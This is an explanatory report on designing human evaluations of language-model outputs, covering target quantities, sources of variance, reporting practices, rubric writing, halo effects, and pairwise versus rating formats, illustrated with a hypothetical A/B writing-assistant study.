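# Designing human evaluations of language-model outputs

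## What a human evaluation measures and how it is usually run

In a human evaluation of language models, people read what the models have written and judge how good it is. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, generate text in reply to a request, called the prompt. A computer can check some replies by running the code or comparing a sum with the known answer, but a cover letter has no single correct answer, so developers and researchers ask people to judge it. Companies use these evaluations to decide whether a new version of a model should replace the old one, and academics use them to support the claim that their method works.

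A human evaluation is an experiment, though teams often treat it as a formality. The team chooses the prompts, the readers and the question the readers answer, and a different choice can produce a different winner.

### Versions A and B

Suppose a company offers a writing assistant that drafts emails, reports and stories. Version A is in use, and version B may replace it. The evaluation team samples prompts from users' past requests, has both versions answer each prompt, and shows the outputs to annotators. The team can pay for 600 judgements.

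In this report, a *system* is a model, a model version or a human writer whose outputs people judge, so A and B are two systems. An *item* is one prompt together with the outputs that the systems produced for it. An *annotator* is a person who judges outputs (some researchers say *rater*). A *judgement* is one annotator's answer to one question about one item, so an annotator who says which of two emails is clearer, and then which is more accurate, has used two of the 600 judgements in the budget.

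The simplest question to ask evaluators is which of two outputs is better. This is called a *pairwise comparison*. A system's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins. One common choice is to count a tie as half a win for each system.

Suppose B wins 330 of the 600 comparisons, with no ties, for a win rate of 55%. The company wants to know how often B would win on next month's requests, with readers who did not take part in the study. That win rate is the *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, argues that every quantitative study should be able to state its target quantity in terms that do not depend on a statistical model. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes the target from the estimator, which is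 the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number, here 55%.

An estimate of 55% can also come from luck. If you flip 600 fair coins, the share of heads will fall outside the range from 46% to 54% about one time in twenty. A test that reports a difference whenever B's share falls outside that range therefore has a *false-positive rate*, the probability of reporting a difference when there is none, of about 5%. *Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size. If B's true win rate is 55%, this test detects the difference about two times in three. Both figures assume 600 independent judgements. In real studies, the effective number is smaller because annotators and prompts are repeated, and a proper power calculation accounts for this.

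### Why "B is better" is incomplete

According to Kahan and colleagues, the definition of a target quantity in a clinical trial has to specify the population of patients, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping treatment early. Most of these have counterparts in a human evaluation. The systems correspond to the treatments, the quality judged corresponds to the outcome, and the win rate is a summary measure. The team must also decide what to do when a system refuses a request or breaks off halfway, which is roughly similar to a patient stopping treatment early. The analogy fits the population less well, because a human evaluation samples from two populations, prompts and annotators.

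The mix of prompts can settle the result by itself. Suppose B wins 60% of comparisons on emails and 45% on stories. If 70% of requests are for emails and the rest for stories, B's overall win rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%. If only 30% are for emails, it is 49.5%, and A is ahead. Neither system has changed. In general

$$W = \sum_x \pi_x w_x,$$

where $\pi_x$ is the share of requests of type $x$ and $w_x$ is B's win rate on that type. Whoever chooses the shares chooses part of the answer.

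Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applied the same kind of weighted sum to public rankings of AI agents, including one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from several software projects. Huang compared the top ten entries in pairs to see whether each lead held when every project counted equally, and required a lead of at least two percentage points. Of the 45 pairs, 5 had a stable winner, 1 had a winner that depended on the weights, and 39 were too close or too uncertain to call. The mix of tasks can matter a good deal in principle, but imprecision was the more common problem among these closely ranked entries.

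Rankings shift more when the prompts differ in language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose between the replies of two models. The votes covered 52 models and 116 languages. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked 52nd for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of that fall may be chance, because rankings from small groups of votes are noisy. But grouping the votes by language separated the models far more than grouping them at random did, which chance does not readily explain.

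Different groups of annotators can also rank models differently. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversation. All three work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, so they have an interest in finding that participants matter. One model from the French company Mistral came 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 5th among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came 2nd and 10th in the same age groups. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. But participants picked their own topics, so older and younger people may have set the models different tasks, and the rankings don't separate differences in taste from differences in task. Arena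 has the same problem because its voters write their own prompts. The writing-assistant team avoids it by sampling prompts and annotators separately, but this means people judge replies to somebody else's request.

The result also depends on which quality people judge. In the same data, Grok-3 ranked 2nd for reasoning and getting the task done, but 8th for communication style. Asking only which model is "better", without specifying a quality, hides that difference.

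A complete claim for the writing assistant might be that, across the requests users sent in a given month and across annotators like those in the pool, B's output wins a stated share of comparisons on overall usefulness, with a tie counted as half a win. The team needs this full version, even if a presentation shortens it, to decide which prompts to sample and whom to recruit.

### Why a second study would give a different number

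If the team ran the study again, the 55% might become 52% or 59%. A new sample of prompts could include more requests that B handles well. A system given the same prompt twice usually writes two different outputs, and one of them may be unusually good. Different annotators want different things from a text, and the same annotator may choose differently when shown the same pair of outputs a week later. The variance that each of these sources adds to the result is called a variance component.

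*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) names two sources of noise that arise before any person is involved. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, prediction noise comes from generating the output afresh, and their variances add up to the total variance. In Wang's example of data noise, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about five, so a lead of two is too small to show which model is better. Wang studied tests that a computer can score. Human evaluations also have noise from differences between annotators and from each annotator's inconsistency.

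Prediction noise is easy to overlook because most teams generate one output per prompt and never see the others the model could have produced. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that between 10% and 34% of the variance in outputs arose within the same model. A dull story from model B is therefore some evidence about B, but it may also partly reflect chance in that one sample.

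### What researchers report

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how computational linguists report their human evaluations. The survey began with 9,172 papers from the field's main conferences between 2023 and 2025, and a keyword search kept 8,408. A vote by three language models narrowed these to 1,891 papers classified as both studying the generation of longer texts and using human evaluation. Of 50 papers checked after this filter had rejected them for lacking a human evaluation, three had one. The team sampled 356 of the remaining papers from 2024 and 2025 to read by hand and excluded 72 that did not qualify, leaving 284.

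For each paper, a reader answered 37 questions about the first human evaluation it described. Twenty of these form the core list, which covers what someone would want to know before relying on the study or repeating it.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| **Task** | |
| Qualities judged | 98.2% |
| Reasons for judging those qualities | 52.1% |
| Earlier work in support of that choice | 25.5% |
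| Guidelines for annotators | 51.8% |
| **Design** | |
| Number of annotators | 76.6% |
| Number of samples judged | 85.1% |
| Power analysis behind the sample size | 0% |
| Recruitment platform | 35.1% |
| Rules for including or excluding annotators | 14.2% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 21.6% |
| Code for, or a picture of, the annotation interface | 28.0% |
| Payment | 28.7% |
| Ethics review | 11.0% |
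| **Analysis** | |
| Annotators' background | 70.9% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46.1% |
| Number of samples behind the agreement figure | 17.0% |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 30.5% |
| Filtering of judgements after collection | 5.7% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18.4% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9.6% |

Among the papers that reported these numbers, the median was three annotators and 170 samples. Three people each answering one question about 170 items would make 510 judgements, so the writing-assistant team's budget of 600 is not unusual. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, and no paper reported using a power analysis to choose its sample size. Only 9.6% (9% in the paper's own text) gave any statistical measure of uncertainty. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Pairwise comparison,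 the form that A and B call for, appeared in 22% of papers.

Mei and colleagues expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20 items, but the median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13. A reader who learns from a typical paper that B won 55% of the time cannot tell whether that result would hold with a second sample of prompts or a fourth annotator.

These rates are generous because the readers counted any mention of an item, without judging whether the information was adequate. But researchers may have taken steps that their papers don't mention, so the 71% figure does not mean that 71% of annotators were unpaid.

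The readers also did not agree especially well with one another. After training, the three junior readers matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions about five test papers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51, which is moderate by the usual conventions. Later in the paper, the figures for what seems to be the same test are 73% and 0.54. After the test, a single reader handled each paper, though one of the lead authors rechecked 105 of them. Given the disagreement between readers and a sampling error of up to three percentage points, a five-point gap between two rows of the table is not worth interpreting. The zero for power analysis is more reliable, because a language model that labelled 125 of the same papers agreed with the human readers on that question every time.

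A second survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers come from largely the same conferences as those in the first survey, so the two partly cover the same literature. Papers reported the number of items for 86.0% of tasks, very close to the figure above, annotator training for 18.7%, and released guidelines for 34.1%. Reporting was consistently worse when people judged a model's outputs than when they built a dataset. If anything, judgements of outputs should be reported better, because a paper's main claim often depends on them. Neither survey covers companies' internal comparisons, which are seldom published.

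### People and model judges

Many teams now use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper and faster. About half of the 284 papers did this. Mei and colleagues found that the share of long-text papers with any human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

But a model judge needs checking, and what teams check it against is people's judgements. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what happens without the check. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that people would accept, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts an answer people accept, and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects one they reject. The judge's expected score is then

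$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a system whose answers people would accept half the time scores 60%. One whose answers they would accept 60% of the time scores 66%, so the judge also shrinks the gap between the two systems from ten percentage points to six. The formula is easy to invert if $q_0$ and $q_1$ are known, but estimating them requires a set of answers that people have judged as well. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 such answers.

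Collecting more machine labels does not solve this problem. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, the judge accepted too many bad answers, and large numbers of its labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones. The choice of judge can also change which model ranks first. Huang reports that on one benchmark of AI agents, experts' labels ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a model judge's labels ranked GPT-4o first. Both cases involved GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger judge may well make fewer errors, but checking this still requires human judgements.

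Those human judgements have to be good enough to serve as a reference. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 model responses to users who disagreed with the model, and a second expert labelled 100 of the same responses. On one of the labels, kappa was 0.52 between the model judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The judge looks nearly as good as a person on that label, but mostly because the experts agreed so little with each other. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used people to check a model judge.

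## Choosing the dimensions and writing the rubric

The writing-assistant team wants to know whether B gives better answers. An annotator asked only which answer is better has to decide what "better" means, and may reward warmth in one email and brevity in the next. So the team names the qualities it cares about and writes a question for each. A quality that annotators judge separately is a *dimension*, and the *rubric* is the set of definitions, scale points and examples they follow. The team should also record why it chose its dimensions, because many of the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed omit this explanation.

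### From a vague aim to a question

The team starts with accuracy because a wrong date in an email does harm however well the email reads. It defines a draft as accurate if every statement of fact is supported by the user's request or, for general knowledge, by a reliable public source. The instructions also say that faults such as spelling mistakes, a stiff tone and a missing paragraph are not factual errors, because some annotators would otherwise count them.

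The team next defines the scale points. On a scale from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), each annotator has to decide what a 3 means. The team can instead tie each point to something visible in the text. In these examples, the user asked the assistant to tell Priya that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday at 3.

| Scale point | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Every factual statement has support | "Tuesday's meeting is now on Thursday at 3." |
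| Minor error | An unsupported statement that would not change what the reader does | "As I mentioned last week, the meeting is now on Thursday at 3." |
| Serious error | A false or unsupported statement that could make the reader act wrongly | "The meeting is now on Thursday at 2." |

Then the team adds borderline cases. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists missing boundary cases and too few examples among the reasons guidelines fail. In an example it takes from earlier crowdsourcing research, the question "Is there a dog in this image?" becomes hard to answer when the image shows a dog that isn't a real animal, a dog half out of the frame, or a wolf. For the writing assistant, an invented detail in a story is an error only if it contradicts the request. "I hope you are well" and a blank left for a date the user never gave are not errors.

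The team runs a pilot to find ambiguous cases it didn't anticipate. In the workflow that Elangovan and colleagues recommend, workers first identify ambiguous cases, and the researchers add a few of these to the instructions with the correct labels before the main annotation begins. For example, three people might independently apply the draft rubric to 20 pairs of outputs and compare their answers. When they disagree, the team finds out why before rewriting anything, because the cause may be a careless reader rather than a bad definition. The team leaves the pilot pairs out of the main study because it has fitted the rubric to them. Elangovan and colleagues also warn that long, hard-to-remember guidelines slow annotators down and lower their agreement, which limits how much the team can add to the rubric.

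### One overall question or several

A single overall question is inexpensive and lets annotators weigh qualities the team forgot to list. It also comes closest to the choice a user makes, but the answer doesn't show which qualities the annotator considered.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lower the overall score people give a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered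 it much less. The regression can't show whether readers cared little about factual errors or seldom noticed them. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were very rare in these texts.

A single rating of a whole text can hide an error, even if it covers only one dimension. Researchers usually define a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tests whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single label. Five language models scored each sentence, and the paper compares people's labels with two ways of combining those scores: the lowest score, so that one bad sentence fails the summary, and the average. On two of the four datasets, people's labels followed the average more closely whichever model did the scoring. On the other two, this held for three of the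 five models. A person also rechecked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found errors in 61. These were the most suspicious sentences, so this is not the error rate of human labels in general, but it is a good reason to ask about each sentence and let the team apply the strict rule itself.

### The halo effect

Annotators may not judge each quality independently, even when each has its own question. In the *halo effect*, a person's general impression of something influences their judgement of its particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues came across this effect in an attention check, where one of the two texts in some pairs was a model's reply to a different prompt. Such a reply is irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still reported more factual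 errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched replies, though not more repetition.

Checking for errors may also influence the overall score. The annotators who checked for errors gave overall scores too, and these tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist had primed them. Part of the difference would arise even without priming, because a person's answers tend to agree with one another. But a team that wants to know what users would choose unprompted should not ask for that choice right after a checklist of errors.

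Two dimensions can correlate without a halo effect, because good texts are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined trained raters' scores for several traits of school essays. The raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. After a statistical model removed what the essays' real quality could explain, the remaining correlation was between zero and 0.26. When the researchers fitted human and machine judges together, the remaining correlation for the same people was 0.36 to 0.59, so halo figures from different studies are hard to compare. A mismatched reply gives better evidence, because the researcher knows which ratings should stay the same.

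### When annotators can only judge plausibility

Giving each dimension to different annotators stops one answer from influencing the next, but it doesn't stop a fluent text from seeming true. Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research in which people more readily believed statements that were easy to process. Hosking and colleagues tested a related idea, that confident text hides its errors. They gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and had crowdworkers mark the errors. The researchers then checked a subset of the outputs carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error were:

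| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the opposite order from the researchers. A team relying on the crowdworkers would have picked the assertive version as the most accurate, even though it had the most errors. The researchers' error rates are imprecise because they rest on roughly 60 outputs or fewer per tone, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 a pair and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

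In a newer study, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about complaints such as heartburn and rashes. Trust fell by two points on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong, but hardly changed with tone. However, participants thought even the tentative answers sounded confident, so this was a weak test of tone. Depending on the case, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that the wrong advice was accurate.

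Judging medical advice takes training that most people lack. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians sort answers from GPT-3, a 2020 model, by accuracy. Members of the public then called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of answers written by doctors. The public's ratings would not have revealed the problem with the low-accuracy answers, though some of those were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the general point that users' satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seems but an invalid measure of whether it is correct.

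Judges may also rely on citations instead of checking an answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web and, in a smaller sample, classified whether each cited page supported its claim. Votes rose with the number of supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Specialists seem less swayed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited sources. These judges slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, drawn from a wider range of sources. The two studies differ in the judges' expertise, their access to sources and the kind of question,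 so we can't tell which of these matters.

Before adding a dimension, then, the team should ask what an annotator would need in order to judge it.

| Dimension | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|
| Clarity, tone | The request and the outputs |
| Faithfulness of a summary | The source document and time to read it |
| Completeness | A reference answer or a list of points to look for |
| Truth of general claims | A search engine and time to use it |
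| Medical or legal soundness | Professional training |

Supplying the material is not always enough. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on crowdworkers and screened them beforehand, yet only 24% passed an attention check that was meant to be easy. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgement. Breaking the task up can help. For example, instead of rating a summary's completeness from 1 to 5, annotators can tick off which facts from a reference summary it contains. Elangovan and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for coherence, because coherence is a property of the whole text.

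### A rubric for A and B

The team settles on accuracy and usefulness. The accuracy question reads:

> Check each sentence of both drafts against the user's request. Select every sentence that states something the request contradicts or does not support, and mark each one as a minor or serious error. Look up any fact that does not depend on the request, such as the date of a public holiday. If you find no errors, select "No errors found". Do not mark spelling, tone or missing information.

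The scale points and borderline cases above go beside it. The usefulness question reads:

> Imagine that you sent this request. Which draft would you rather have, considering how much you would need to change before using it? Assume that the facts in both drafts are correct. Do not prefer a draft just because it is longer. If you would be equally happy with either, select "No preference".

This question needs examples too. A draft that leaves out something the user asked for needs more work than one with an extra sentence, and a refusal counts as leaving the user to write the draft from scratch. The definition would work for a rating as well as for a choice between two drafts, and which format is best is a separate decision.

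Different annotators answer the two questions, because someone who has just marked an error won't forget it when told to assume that the facts are correct. If each pair gets one answer to each question, the 600 judgements cover 300 pairs.

The usefulness question records what people expect to find useful, which may differ from what saves them time. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu even though they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. To learn whether B saves time, the company would have to watch people write emails with it.

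### Combining the dimensions

Suppose B wins 56% of the 300 usefulness comparisons, with no ties, but serious errors appear in 10% of its drafts, compared with 6% of A's. Whether the team judges A or B to be better depends on how it combines the two results.

The study could name usefulness as the *primary outcome*, the one result on which its conclusion rests, and report accuracy as secondary. B would then win because it is rated more useful. This approach is simple, and it avoids the extra false positives that come from testing several outcomes and announcing whichever one succeeds. But B's higher error rate can then get little attention in the report.

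A composite puts both results into one score. B's net lead on usefulness is 56 − 44 = 12 percentage points, and on accuracy it is 4 points behind. If accuracy has weight $w$, B's combined lead is

$$12(1-w) - 4w = 12 - 16w,$$

so B is ahead whenever accuracy gets less than 75% of the weight. The weights amount to an exchange rate. At equal weights, one more seriously wrong draft per hundred cancels out one point of net lead on usefulness, and a company whose customers act on those emails may find that far too cheap. Overlapping dimensions distort a composite further. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), ratings of response quality and task completion correlated at 0.793 across 776 conversations, while naturalness stood further apart. An equal-weighted average of the three would give two thirds of its weight to something close to a single quality.

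A gate puts accuracy first. The team can apply it to each pair, so that a draft with a serious error loses to a draft without one, and usefulness decides the remaining pairs. If errors occur independently in the two drafts and are unrelated to usefulness, B's win rate falls to about 53%. The team can instead apply the gate to the whole system and reject B, however useful people find it, if its serious-error rate exceeds A's by more than, say, two percentage points.

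For a product that sends emails in its users' names, the second gate makes more sense, because a pleasant draft for one customer does not make up for a wrong date sent to another. The gate needs a rule for uncertainty, since with 300 pairs the four-point gap in error rates has a margin of error of about four points either way. A rule that requires evidence that B is no more than two points worse could easily fail B even if the two systems were equally accurate. Passing B unless there is evidence that it is worse could let a real increase in errors through. The team keeps the usefulness win rate as its primary outcome, adds the system-level gate, and has to choose between these two rules before anyone sees the results.

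## Pairwise choices, ratings, rankings and ties

For the usefulness question, annotators choose which of two drafts they would rather have. They could instead rate each draft from 1 to 5, or say how much better one draft is than the other. The format determines what the team can learn from an answer, and it can change which system ranks higher.

| Format | What the annotator does | What the team records | What the team loses |
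|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Sees two outputs and must pick one | A winner | Whether the annotator saw any difference |
| Choice with a tie option | Sees two outputs and picks one or "No preference" | A winner or a tie | The size of the difference, and whether either output is any good |
| Graded preference | Sees two outputs and picks "much better", "better" or "about the same" | A winner and a rough margin | Whether either output is any good |
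| Separate ratings | Scores each output, for example from 1 to 5 | A score for each output | Differences too small to change the score |
| Ranking | Puts several outputs in order | The order | The distances between outputs |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of several outputs, often four | The two extremes | The order of the outputs in between |

Ranking and best-worst scaling need at least three outputs, so they can't be used to compare A and B alone. With outputs from four systems, a ranking orders all six pairs, and picking the best and worst orders five of them. But these comparisons come from one person in one sitting, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

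### How comparison removes differences in scale use

One annotator may give most drafts a 4 while a stricter one gives the same drafts a 2. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and then compare the same paintings in pairs. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. Some of these differences may come from the paintings, because the experts worked in three groups that each judged a different genre.

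To see what a comparison removes, suppose annotator $k$ gives output $i$ the rating

$$r_{ki} = a_k + b_k q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the output's quality, $a_k$ is the annotator's leniency and $b_k$, a positive number, is how widely the annotator spreads the scores. When one annotator rates both drafts, the difference between the ratings is $b_k(q_B - q_A)$, and leniency cancels out. A choice records only which draft is better, so $b_k$ drops out too. Differences in taste remain.

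Ratings therefore cause the most trouble when one annotator rates A's drafts and another rates B's. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, avoided this by having the same three people rate both stories in each of 50 pairs. One story came from a complete brief and the other from a brief that arrived in stages. The three people's ratings differed substantially, but the stories from complete briefs still scored 0.53 points higher on structure on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.74).

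In the painting study, the experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparing took about 108 hours and rating about 7, mostly because the experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both formats used the same number of judgements. Paintings are quick to take in, so the result may not carry over to long texts.

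A tie option brings back a little of the problem, because annotators differ in how large a difference they need to see before choosing a winner. Some of the painting experts never called a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of the pairs.

### What a comparison cannot show

Pairwise choices show which output is better, but not whether either is good. If every draft from A deserves a 1 and every draft from B deserves a 2, B wins every comparison even though its drafts are useless. It would also win every comparison if the scores were 4 and 5. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, addressed this by replacing the single tie option with "Both Good" and "Both Bad". This requires no extra judgements, but it identifies bad pairs only when the listener has no preference. A listener who slightly prefers one of two bad recordings can either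 choose that recording or report that both are bad, but can't do both.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one output is than another. B could save users a few seconds on 60% of emails and produce drafts that need complete rewriting on the other 40%, and it would still win 60% of comparisons. Graded preferences would capture some of this, but to turn them into a single score, the team has to decide how many "better" answers equal one "much better", and annotators may not agree on what "much" means.

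### When a forced choice adds noise

Suppose annotators see no difference in usefulness in 40% of pairs, and B wins 60% of the rest. If the annotators have to choose, and guess at random when they see no difference, B's expected win rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%. If they can choose a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, the expected rate is also 56%. But guessing raises the variance of a single judgement from 0.146 to 0.246, so the team would need about 500 forced choices to match the precision of 300 judgements with a tie option.

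An annotator who must choose the more accurate of two equally accurate drafts may pick the longer one, the friendlier one or the one on the left instead of guessing at random. If annotators favor friendlier drafts and B's are usually friendlier, B will appear more accurate.

The problem is likely to affect A and B because they are versions of the same product. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Arena, the public voting site. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and in 35% of those between unrelated models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also found that Arena models with similar win rates tied more often (the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575).

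Two systems can tie even when one is better, because some prompts leave little room for a difference. If a user asks only for the date of a public holiday, both systems will probably give the same answer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones. It also found that rating methods predicted later results slightly better when they didn't update scores after a tie.

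Annotators may also miss a difference that matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both can split votes evenly, so collecting more votes won't distinguish them, but giving annotators more time or better sources might.

Some annotators use the tie option too freely. In the painting study, experts who marked more ties tended to agree less with the group, which suggests they marked ties where their colleagues could see differences. Forcing them to choose would have recovered some information about those differences.

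### Studies that compared the formats

A fair comparison of formats has to use the same outputs in each, because agreement depends heavily on which outputs people are judging. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed much more when the systems were clearly good, middling and poor than when several were close in quality.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or gave a graded preference between two translations without marking errors. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats. The study covered five pairs of systems for Chinese to English and five for English to German, all chosen to be close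 in quality. Agreement in the table is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Graded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
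| Time per output, relative to the first format | 100% | about 120% | about 40% |
| System pairs with a significant difference (5% level) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

All three formats put the same system ahead in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, both kinds of error marking favoured one English-to-German system and graded preference favoured the other, but the difference under graded preference could be chance (p = 0.258). Graded preference found a significant difference in more pairs than either kind of error marking and took less than half as long, although Song and colleagues worry that it misses subtle differences because it produces so many ties. The formats may measure different things, since a translator can prefer a text for reasons that no error label covers. Some of the differences could also come from experience, because the translators marked single translations in 2023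 and did the other two tasks in 2024.

Seeing both texts made error marking much more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. When an annotator catches an error in only one draft but both drafts contain it, it looks like a difference between the systems, so the writing-assistant team has good reason to show both drafts in its accuracy question.

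Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tried six methods on texts from four models, all now old. Two of the methods were interviews and written comments. The other four produced scores, and they ranked the models as follows:

| Model | Ratings, 1 to 5 | Yes or no for each quality | Pairwise choice | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
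| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Luminous Base | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Popp and colleagues write that Mistral came last under every method, but their own best-worst scores put it second. Three different models took second place across the methods. Chance could easily have changed the order of the lower places, because each method had only five participants, a different group each time, and each model contributed only two texts, its best and its worst. Popp and colleagues say that the study was too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

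In the study, participants took an average of 26 minutes to rate eight texts on ten qualities and 61 minutes to compare them in pairs. Each pairwise answer was quicker, at roughly 13 seconds compared with 20 for a rating, but eight texts make 28 pairs, so participants gave 280 pairwise answers and only 80 ratings. In general, $n$ outputs make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so two systems make only one pair per prompt.

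In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 dialogues, each with two possible replies. The students rated every reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which reply they preferred and by how much. Agreement between students was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. This result contradicts the common belief that preferences are more reliable.

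The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the preference they stated in only 60% of cases. In another 28%, the student had a preference in only one format, and in the remaining 12% the preferred reply changed. Students did not repeat either format, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. The instructions also left "quality" undefined, so a student may have rated a reply for its safety and then preferred another for its helpfulness. The study did not rank systems, so its results don't show whether the format would have changed which system won.

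Comparison therefore has a smaller and less consistent advantage for text than the painting study suggests. Steen and Markert tested formats on summaries and found that the better format depended on the dimension being judged.

### Scores for three or more systems

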